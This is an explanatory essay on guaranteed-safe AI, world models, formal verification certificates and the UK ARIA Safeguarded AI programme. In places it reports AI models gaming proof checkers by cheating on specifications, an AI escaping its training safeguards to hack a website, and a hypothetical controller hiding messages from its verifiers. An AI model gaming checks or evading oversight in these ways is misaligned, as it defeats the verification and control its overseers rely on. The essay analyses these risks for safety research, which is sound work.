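These tests are very weak evidence about safety. The only cost function was the distance between the predicted state and the goal photograph, with no guardrail cost and no critic. The team did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the model had seen few larger ones. That limit was easy to enforce because it applied to the action itself and didn't require finding a person or a cup among the 360,448 numbers that represent a state. Speed limits and forbidden zones for the arm would be equally easy to enforce, but a rule against frightening a patient would be harder because it depends on more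 than the arm's movement.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its value at $3.5 billion before the investment. In its launch statement, on the website of its investor Cathay Capital, AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe".

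The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told reporters that the company would begin with fundamental research and would not have a product within months. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* adds that the company plans to release open-source code, and that Michael Rabbat, a member of V-JEPA 2's core team, leads its work on world models. A September 2026 TechCrunch report, listed on ClawBeat, was headlined "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets", so outsiders may have to wait for details.

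### How much it lets designers know, and whether it can compete

The design is most helpful for knowing what an AI is trying to achieve. Designers write the intrinsic costs, whereas a trained agent's aims may be hidden in its weights. Byrnes agrees that it is useful to know which part is the world model and which is the critic, even if each contains a trillion unreadable numbers. Engineers could also record every plan the actor considered and its score, but they could not read the predicted states that led to the score. They could guarantee limits on the robot's movements but not on what those movements cause. A world model that people could read and verify would partly solve these problems.

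The design starts well on competitiveness. Its knowledge comes from video rather than from rules people wrote, so it avoids the mistake Sutton described, and it improves with scale. When Assran and colleagues enlarged the encoder from 300 million to a billion weights, the model's score for predicting what a cook would do next rose from 32.7 to 38.0.

Planning further ahead is harder. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100 possible two-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. LeCun proposes planning in large, abstract steps and then filling in the details, but V-JEPA 2 relied on people to supply photographs of the intermediate stages.

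LeCun is also betting that language models will stall. He said in a May 2025 interview, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that scaling them up would never produce human-level AI, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still considers them a dead end. He concedes that they are becoming very good at writing code, and they have continued to improve quickly since he made the bet. A robot arm that moves cups can't yet be compared with them on most work that companies pay for, so nobody has measured the design's safety tax. The two approaches can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and they suggest using language to state a robot's goals.

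The guardrails may hold the design back. A world model can learn from more video without much human effort, but people have to think of each new hazard, label examples of it and test the detector. The more an AI can do, the more hazards there are. People would also need to repeat some of this work whenever the world model changed. One of Byrnes's readers proposed that the model's most abstract levels should change very little over any five-year period, so that people could keep up. At recent growth rates, a rival's computing power for training would increase about 3,000-fold in that time.

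## How would a world model and a verifier keep an AI's actions within proven limits?

Guaranteed safe AI uses a world model mainly to check plans, whereas LeCun's design plans with a learned world model whose predictions people can't read. An AI that nobody has to trust proposes an action, and a verifier allows it only if there is a proof that, according to the model, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below a set limit. People have to be able to inspect the model, because the proof gives little assurance if the model is wrong. A good record of predictions is not enough to ensure safety, because errors in what a system observes or remembers can also lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*.

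### From open agency to guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. The name comes from Eric Drexler, who had argued for splitting large tasks among separate roles, such as planning, deciding and auditing, instead of giving them to one opaque system.

A trained agent learns how the world works, plans and acts, all inside one network. davidad wanted to separate these jobs. AI services would write a model of the world in a formal language, and people would review it much as programmers review one another's code. Other services would help people state what they wanted in the model's terms. Training would then produce a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a checker would have to prove limits on how badly the policy could perform.

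The plan depended on several assumptions. People would have to be able to understand a model accurate enough for the job. There would have to be a set of measurable features of the future that, if all kept near zero, would make catastrophe unlikely. The checking would have to become practical before somebody built something dangerous. davidad thought that if any of these assumptions was wrong, people would find out before switching the system on, so the plan would fail without causing a disaster. He now calls the post largely outdated because he has replaced it with a research programme at ARIA, a British public agency.

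Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put more weight on proof itself. They argue that an AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was very hard. People could therefore accept code from an AI they distrust if it came with a proof that it met their requirements. They would extend this rule to machines, so that a graphics chip would not run a program without a valid proof and a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence without one. A terrorist using AI to design a virus would then face a barrier at every stage, from designing the virus to spreading it with drones.

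They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, where current protection is sometimes weak. They note that for 15 years the code that guarded American nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000.

davidad was also a lead author of the paper that gave the approach its present name. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, were 17 researchers, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio. They ask for a number where Tegmark and Omohundro often speak of what is provably impossible. A developer might have to show, for example, that a system has at most a one in a million chance of causing a serious accident in a year. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone can't give a comparable assurance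 for AI, they argue, because testers may miss a fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

### How good each part could be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
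|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 4: simplified models proved faithful to the laws of physics |
| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
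| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran for ever | 9: a proved upper limit on the chance of failure |

Level 5, the top level for world models, uses no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Designers can also mix levels. For example, a robot's makers might have an excellent model of its motors and a much cruder one of the people around it.

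LeCun's learned model would be at level 1. Level 4 of the specification has the same weakness as the neurosymbolic hybrids, since a rule about pedestrians fails if the network that recognises pedestrians has learned something else. Designers can sometimes avoid this by writing a rule for the whole system, such as one against collisions. It's hard to define what it means for a camera network to recognise every object correctly, but a collision is much easier to define.

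For the verifier, Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where a search of limited length comes with a calculation of how much it has left uncovered. They don't need level 10, where a person could read the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof of any length. People only have to understand the checker.

### A certificate for a flooded tank

Suppose a storm has filled a tank with 3 metres of water, to within 7 centimetres of the brim. An AI has to write a controller, a program that runs the pumps. According to the world model, under this controller the water will fall by a centimetre each minute with probability two-thirds, or rise by a centimetre with probability one-third if the rain is heavy. The job ends when the tank is empty. The specification allows at most a 1% chance that the tank overflows first.

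Along with the controller, the AI supplies a certificate, which here is a rule that gives every water level a risk score. The score is 0.01 at the starting level. It doubles with each centimetre the water rises and halves with each centimetre it falls. The verifier checks that the score is never negative, that it starts at 0.01 and that it is at least 1 when the tank overflows. It is, because seven doublings give 1.28. Finally, the verifier checks that the score never rises on average. From a level with score $s$, the average score a minute later is

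$$\frac{1}{3} \times 2s + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{s}{2} = s$$

These facts are enough to prove the guarantee. Imagine running the system a vast number of times, and freezing the score of each run once it reaches 1 or more. Freezing a score can't raise the average, so the average over all the runs never exceeds 0.01. Each run that has overflowed contributes at least 1, and no run contributes less than zero. Therefore

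$$P(\text{overflow}) \times 1 \le 0.01$$

The tank has at most a 1% chance of ever overflowing, however long the job takes. The verifier never has to calculate the exact figure, which is just under 0.8%.

Mathematicians call a score that behaves this way a supermartingale. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses one neural network as the controller and trains a second to supply the score. For a 99% guarantee, the score must start at 1 or less and be at least 100 in every unsafe state, which is the earlier condition multiplied by 100. The score must also fall by some minimum amount on average until the system reaches its target. In the tank example, this would prove that the pumps finish the job as well as avoid an overflow.

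Both networks can be opaque, because the verifier only has to confirm that the score meets the conditions in every state. But there may be infinitely many states, as there are for the position and speed of a robot arm. Žikelić and colleagues assume that nearby states lead to nearby results, so a checker can test a grid of points and put limits on what happens between them. With 100 points for each variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and 100 billion billion for ten. Their experiments covered three simulated control tasks.

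Later work covers more complicated requirements. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) can handle requirements such as a robot having to keep returning to its charger while staying out of danger. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of long-run requirements, certificates always exist that guarantee a probability arbitrarily close to the true probability of meeting the requirement. These certificates may still be very hard to find, which is a good reason to have a powerful AI search for them.

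If the AI's certificate fails the check, the AI has to try again. Once a certificate passes, the controller can start work, and a monitor compares the water level with the model's predictions. If they differ too much, the monitor switches control to a simpler system that people already trust, such as an emergency outlet.

### When the model is slightly wrong

The 1% limit applies to the tank in the model. Suppose that, for any set of outcomes, the real probability at each step differs from the model's by at most 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps, these errors can add up to 0.1, so the limit for that period becomes

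$$0.01 + 1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.11$$

or 11%. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation. If a model has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, it stays right for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is 90.5% for these numbers.

The guarantee soon disappears over longer periods unless the model is extremely accurate:

| Largest error per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
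|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.00001 | 2% | 11% | no guarantee |
| 0.000001 | 1.1% | 2% | 11% |

A thousand steps is long enough for the tank, which takes about 900 minutes to empty on average, but it covers less than two minutes for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

These limits have to allow for the worst case because the calculation can't distinguish harmless errors in the model from dangerous ones. An error of 0.0001 in the forecast of ordinary rain would hardly matter. But an error of the same size could also mean that the modellers left out a 1 in 10,000 chance each minute that a pipe bursts and floods the tank. Over 1,000 minutes, that adds up to a 9.5% chance of disaster.

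Much larger errors are possible. If the storm is so heavy that the water is as likely to rise as to fall, the tank has a 98% chance of overflowing before it empties. The certificate would still be a correct proof, but for a different storm from the one that occurred.

The monitor should help with heavy rain. The model predicts that the water will fall by about 33 centimetres in the first 100 minutes, so somebody would notice if it didn't. But in the heavier storm, there is nearly an even chance that the tank will overflow before then, so the monitor has to respond to a rising level as well as to a poor forecast. The monitor can't detect the burst pipe in advance, because nothing looks unusual until the pipe bursts.

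Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a design that depends less on long forecasts. The verifier keeps checking that the simpler controller could still recover from whatever the AI's controller does over the next couple of steps, rather than proving that the AI's controller will behave well until the end. In the tank example, the AI could run the pumps in any way while there was enough room below the brim for the emergency outlet to take over. The designers would still have to prove that the outlet could cope with the storm. They would also need a safe fallback, which isn't always simple. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can make a self-driving car safe by switching off its controller on the motorway.

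### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make the landing software fail. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

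He thinks the worst AI threats would be much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require a proof of safety, but predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating the whole body. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

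A reader of Dickson's essay replied that a synthesiser could check something much simpler, such as whether a sequence is on a list of known pathogens. That would be useful and wouldn't require a simulated body, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen, which is the danger that a powerful AI would add.

Ammann's main reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Engineers use the term "sound overapproximation" for a model that allows for everything that might happen, and perhaps more.

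In the tank example, if the chance of a rise is $p$, the average score after a minute is $0.5 + 1.5p$ times the current one. This factor is at most 1 whenever $p$ is a third or less, so the certificate is also valid for every lighter storm, and the designers don't need to know $p$ exactly. A more cautious upper bound on $p$ weakens the guarantee. If the designers could say only that $p$ was at most 40%, the best score of this type would guarantee a limit of 5.9% instead of 0.8%.

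A world model that allows for too many possibilities can make the system useless. In the previous section's hospital, a robot had to stay at least half a metre from patients. Suppose the designers don't know how people move, so their model allows for anyone lunging in any direction at 2 metres a second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it has to keep 1.5 metres away from everyone, and it can never pass a patient in a corridor 2 metres wide. If the model assumed that people walk normally, the robot could pass, but the model would be wrong about a patient who trips.

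One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to expect overapproximations that are both sound and useful. That is fair for biology, but the tank is a counterexample, and so are many of the machines that engineers already model this way. The commenter also said that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too harsh, since the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor checks whether the model still fits.

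Dickson also accuses supporters of promising that complex systems will never fail. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the framework requires a limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. That is true of the 2024 paper, though Tegmark and Omohundro did write about AI that "provably cannot" do certain things. Even a small probability of harm may not be reassuring. If a synthesiser had a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with each order, it would probably make one within its first hundred orders.

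Another objection is that a buyer has to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturer might have added a secret component or soldered something badly, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require constant physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro's supporters want hardware that detects tampering and erases its own keys. This would make inspection easier, but the hardware would have to be built and checked first.

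A learned model might save a lot of work if its errors could be measured. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while also building a simpler symbolic version for the verifier. Researchers can already measure the error of some such simplifications. They could use a measured error directly in the calculation above, but only for situations like those where they measured it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations.

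### What counts as harm?

The tank's specification is easy to write because everyone agrees on what an overflow is, but harm to people is much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. If designers substituted something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, a capable AI might reduce complaints without reducing harm, for example by persuading people that complaining is useless.

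Learning the specification from data doesn't remove the difficulty. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that most of the subjects we would like AI to make predictions about, including what people actually want, have no established truth to train on. We have only what people have said, and they often contradict each other. He wants to train a system to infer the probable truth behind such statements, which would lead to a different kind of safeguard.

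davidad does not try to define everything people want. He looks for a formal condition that would limit the worst outcomes and secure some minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. He compares this to the law, which has reduced harm by drawing increasingly clear lines. The comparison is helpful, but courts can decide what a law means after something unexpected happens. A verifier needs the exact meaning beforehand.

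Another reader asked Ammann how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, or a rule against exploiting it. The framework's usual method is to list a range of things people might do and require the plan to be safe for all of them. This can work for people walking near a robot, because they can only move so far in a second. But after a conversation, people could do almost anything. If the model includes all those possibilities, no verifier could ever approve a sentence for the AI to say, and a narrower model would leave out some of the people the AI might influence.

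This suggests the approach is best suited to jobs such as running a power grid, where an AI affects people through a few physical quantities. It seems unsuitable for a general adviser, at least until somebody finds a much better way to describe what an adviser can do to people.

### The AI that proposes the plan is still opaque

Dalrymple and colleagues place no requirements on how the AI works, as long as the verifier can check what it produces. A proof is valid whether the AI that found it is honest, deceptive or lucky, but the designers can't learn from it why the AI chose one permitted plan over another.

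Mistakes in the world model may matter if the AI is good at finding them. A reader of davidad's post described the goal with a standard thought experiment, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without having any other large effect on the world. People would write a theorem that a policy does exactly this, and a powerful AI would search for a policy that satisfies it. But the reader warned that an AI capable of finding such a policy would put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. Among the policies that satisfy it, the AI might find one that is safe in the model but dangerous outside it.

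davidad's answer is to use a large set of models and to accept only policies that are safe in all of them. An AI with a harmful plan would then have to fool every model, and a single model that predicted the harm would be enough to reject the plan. This should catch tricks that at least one modeller has allowed for. But suppose a pump controller could switch the pumps on and off in a pattern that sent a message to another computer. A model of the tank might contain a thousand different storms and still leave out the other computer.

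### What grows with computing power, and what doesn't

The division of labour is a good answer to Sutton's argument. People don't have to understand the AI that writes the controllers, so developers can use the most powerful model available and replace it when a better one appears. More computing power helps that model search for certificates and helps the verifier check them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers can reuse a world model and a specification with each new AI, whereas they have to repeat thorough tests for every one. If they are right, the safety tax might fall over time.

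They also suggest that a world model can be much simpler than the behaviour it is used to check. The rules of chess are far shorter than any program that plays chess well. AlphaZero started with the rules, and its play improved enormously with practice while the rules stayed the same.

According to davidad, the game-playing program MuZero shows that a system with a separate world model can be very capable. But MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its own model of each game, and davidad notes that nobody trained this model to be readable. So even in games, the most general system learned its world model, the part that is meant to be readable in guaranteed safe AI.

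The rules of chess also don't change, and they describe everything that can happen on the board. A world model of a hospital or an economy needs far more rules, and somebody has to update them. A verifier can't check those rules itself, which is the weakness Sutton found in planning programs.

davidad hopes that AI will write most of the models and that people will only review them. He points to Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines of code. If each person reads 200 lines an hour, that comes to about 7,500 years of full-time work for every billion lines. A very large company can manage this over decades, but a safety project may not have decades. davidad also raises the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. AI may be able to help with the reviewing as well, but then people need a reason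 to trust its help. Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep the specification in human hands for this reason, with AI as an assistant.

A verified system also has to give up every action it can't prove safe, while an ordinary rival can try those actions. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he calls it "uncompetitive" as a substitute for generally capable AI. The reader who asked Ammann about psychology also wanted to know what share of valuable work would be left if AI did only tasks people could verify.

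Tegmark argued in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* that AGI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a medicine without them. Aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices already have to meet strict safety standards. A company that used guaranteed safe AI in one of those industries would have less to fear from a cheaper rival, because the rival would need a certificate too.

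## What happened when a British public programme tried to build such a system?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds research unlikely to happen otherwise, made David Dalrymple (davidad) director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to test his ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It is probably the largest practical test of the verifier approach so far, although ARIA cancelled the part that was meant to supply the machine learning.

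### The original plan

Every ARIA programme has a thesis, a document that sets out what the programme is meant to show. This programme's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep those actions within agreed limits.

Dalrymple planned to build the gatekeeper from adapted copies of leading general models. Some copies would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. He wanted these copies to have roughly human ability. The copies that searched for proofs could be far more capable, since a small verified program would check their proofs.

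The thesis gives an example of a specification for an AI controller:

$$P(\text{the AI harms someone who would be unharmed if it did nothing}) < \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Suppose the AI runs a power grid, and losing power counts as harm. If a storm cuts off a house that would have lost power anyway, the AI has not broken the rule. If the AI redirects the supply and cuts off a house that would otherwise have kept its power, that counts against it, even if a thousand other houses keep theirs as a result. The rule is therefore much stricter than an instruction to minimise power cuts.

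Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different kind of sceptic. ARIA originally called the first one "scaffolding" and now calls it "tooling":

| Area | What it would produce | What the sceptic says |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language for world models and specifications, and a proof checker | Nobody can define safety precisely in the real world |
| Machine learning | AI that helps write models and proofs, and a controller with proven limits | Such a system could not compete on cost |
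| Applications | A system that an organisation uses in practice | Everyone would choose ordinary AI anyway |

The machine-learning area had to produce a controller that beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience in simulation. The applications area had to find a use that would be worth billions of pounds if everyone adopted it, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

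Dalrymple had Sutton's argument in mind from the start and quoted *The Bitter Lesson* in the thesis. He agreed that people could not write down everything an AI needs to know about the world. The tooling area would instead provide a general language in which experts and AI could write many different models, much as differential equations can describe both a pendulum and an epidemic.

### The gatekeeper as a policy

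Dalrymple also hoped to change how the world develops AI. If scientists everywhere came to agree that gatekeepers worked, governments and companies might promise to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with proven limits.

Dalrymple used a simplified game-theory model to work out when such a promise might hold. Anyone who keeps it gives up most of the profit from unrestricted AI for a while, in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. The temptation to break it grows if the wait is long or the safe systems earn very little in the meantime. He thought the agreement could last if the safe systems secured humanity against rogue AI in less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would.

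Under such an agreement, a gatekeeper system would need only a twentieth of the economic value of the best ordinary AI, because nobody would be allowed to run the better system. Without the agreement, it would face the open competition that Sutton's argument is about.

### What ARIA paid for

ARIA started with the mathematics. Its web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects, one of which studies supermartingales, the risk scores behind the flooded-tank certificate. The teams were to write a dissertation-length definition of the new languages together. ARIA also offered £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

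ARIA began the applications area with £5.4 million for finding out what users needed, collecting data and setting benchmarks. Nine teams received funding, the University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned to pick two to four areas in July 2026 and to have products or real trials in each by the end of 2027.

One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described and picked out the most promising uses for the technology. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners, but gives no figures for money saved or shortages avoided, and no proven limit on any risk. ARIA reports no measured results from the other eight teams either, which is not surprising because it had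 paid them to prepare for a second phase.

The machine-learning area was the most ambitious part. In June 2025, ARIA offered £18 million, almost a third of the whole budget, to a single organisation in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The winner had to be a British non-profit with a secure facility, excellent cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. Applicants had up to 40 pages to explain how they would run the organisation, but only ten for their technical plans.

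ARIA was so demanding because a method for making AI obey any specification would also make it obey a harmful one. Dalrymple therefore wanted the work kept secret and an independent-minded board to decide what to release.

### The cancellation

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests the length of tasks AI can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for "to come online soon by default".

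Shortly before the deadline for applications, Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple had not realised that he could, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The strict conditions may also have contributed to the decision. The first thesis had already raised the question of whether ARIA would attract strong enough applicants to Britain for this area, and an organisation that met every requirement would have had only two years to do the research. But Dalrymple did not give the conditions as a reason, and he made the decision before he could have read all the applications.

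ARIA later dropped the second phase of the applications area too, so nobody would go on to build the products for power grids or clinical trials. It let the nine existing projects finish and said it might extend a few of them. ARIA explained that the programme had been meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot. That aim made sense only if developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a person who uses a different AI without one. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might do this.

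### The second thesis

By May 2026, Dalrymple had become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, had become its director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the £18 million has moved to tooling and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, starting with cybersecurity.

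The same month, ARIA offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build important software and prove it secure. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives recent examples of what attackers might soon be able to do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

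Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Ammann (2026) supports this in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, but thinks it leaves attackers with an advantage, because organisations often take a long time to install a fix and each fix closes only one hole. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's HACMS programme produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers failed to break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

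Verification is hard to apply to large systems because it takes so much work. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of a small operating system. At that rate, about 340 lines per person per year, a million lines would take around 2,900 person-years. ARIA wants to find out how far AI can reduce the work.

Each team works in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, it builds a piece of software and proves that it meets a specification. An independent team that has been able to watch the work then spends a week trying to break in. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose a harder target. One suggested target is SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. A flaw in an SSH program could give an attacker control of millions of machines.

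Software also avoids some of the difficulties of modelling the world. An attacker who works over a network can only send data to a program, and the program's code determines what happens next, so nobody has to predict the weather or how a patient in a corridor will behave. But the proofs don't cover attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with software before delivery. According to the call, the kinds of attack it addresses account for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs wouldn't prevent most of that cost.

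ARIA eventually gave £22 million to eight projects, which are due to finish by the end of November 2027. In December 2026, ARIA was still inviting more teams to apply. It had published no results from the attacks on the new software, so it's too early to say how well the proofs hold up.

### Did the bitter lesson strike again?

The cancellation looks like another example for Sutton's list. ARIA was about to pay specialists to adapt general models for a particular purpose when it decided that newer general models would soon do much of that work anyway.

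In Sutton's examples, however, the general method outperformed a specialised rival when the two were compared. Here, the work that the £18 million would have funded was cancelled before anyone could compare its results with what ordinary models can do. Dalrymple expected "many" of the capabilities to arrive by default, but not necessarily all. AI companies have their own reasons to make models better at programming and mathematics, but they have less reason to develop a way of training controllers that come with a proof, which was also part of the cancelled work.

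The episode also provides little evidence about whether people could build and check a world model of something as complicated as a national power grid, because ARIA dropped the second applications phase before any team could find out.

ARIA is more optimistic and argues that better general models make the verifier more useful because they make proofs easier to find. Models had begun to produce verified code from a specification alone by the time of the 2026 call. Dalrymple adds that AI companies could use the programme's free tools to train their models. Cheating would be harder than in training based on tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them.

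On this reading, ARIA stopped funding work that others would do anyway and moved the money to work they might not do. That seems a sensible decision for a small public agency, whether or not the original plan would have worked. But if the leading models turn out to be worse at proofs than Dalrymple expected, ARIA no longer has a specialised team to fill the gap.

Even if proofs became easy to produce, Ammann acknowledges that getting the specifications right for a real system would remain very hard. The programme also wants AI to help write the specifications and models, and the checker can't catch mistakes in those, so it matters how far people can trust the AI. Ammann's thesis lists as an open question whether people will still be able to steer the leading AI models through 2030.

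### A different aim

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted to govern powerful AI by allowing it to act only within proven limits, and he expected such systems to eventually help defend humanity against rogue AI. The 2026 thesis puts defence first, and the programme no longer relies on people agreeing to put a gatekeeper around their AI. For example, a verified SSH program keeps out an attacker whether or not the attacker's AI has safeguards.

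Events have supported the choice of cybersecurity. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The British government's response two days later included money for AI tools that look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. This work is closer to finding and fixing flaws than to proving that software has none.

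Some of the first aim survives, since ARIA says the eight projects include work on containing AI agents. A verified barrier could stop an agent from reaching a network it isn't permitted to use. This would be valuable, given that an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website, according to a September 2026 report. But the barrier wouldn't check what an agent does with the access it has. An AI that runs a power grid needs access to the switches, and its operators still couldn't prove that it will use them safely without the kind of world model that ARIA originally set out to build.

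## Can AI do the work of making AI systems provable and readable?

ARIA stopped paying for specialised machine learning because it expected ordinary AI models to become good at proofs anyway. The same expectation supports the best recent reply to Sutton, who argued from AI's history that methods built on human knowledge lose because people can't add knowledge as fast as computing power grows. If AI models write the programs, the world models and the proofs, the supply of readable and checked work can grow with computing power too, and people would only have to say what they wanted and run a checker.

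### What a proof used to cost

seL4, the operating-system core from the previous section, is the usual example of how much work such proofs used to take. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500. People wrote the proof by hand, and it is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code. The group estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and the invention of new tools. Other estimates range from 20 person-years, the figure on the website System Knowledge, to 27.

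Proofs on this scale work. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who looked for errors in compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions. They spent about six years of computer time testing CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. seL4's developers still test their kernel, partly because the proof assumes that some of the code is correct.

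### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, and it doesn't matter who suggested the answer or why. Each step of a formal proof is about as easy to check, and the checker rejects the whole proof if one step fails.

A proof checker protects people from a bad proof, but not from an author who changes what is being proved without saying so. Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof used, has a command called "sorry" that makes the checker accept a step without proof. An author could also assume something false, from which anything follows, or rewrite the specification so that every program meets it. When Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested how well language models write formally verified programs in 2025, they had to write filters for these tricks.

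*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) went further, with a grading program that copies into a clean version of the project only the parts the AI was allowed to write, and rejects any unproved assumption that isn't on an approved list. For the specifications that the best AI agent failed to prove, the grader rejected 14% of the agent's attempts as cheating. So an untrusted AI author is a practical problem, but ordinary code that people can read deals with much of it.

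### Programs that come with proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications, mostly for short programs. "Vericoding" is their word for having a language model write a program from a specification and prove that it is correct. They tested nine models in three languages. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. These are the results for the main set of tasks:

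| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

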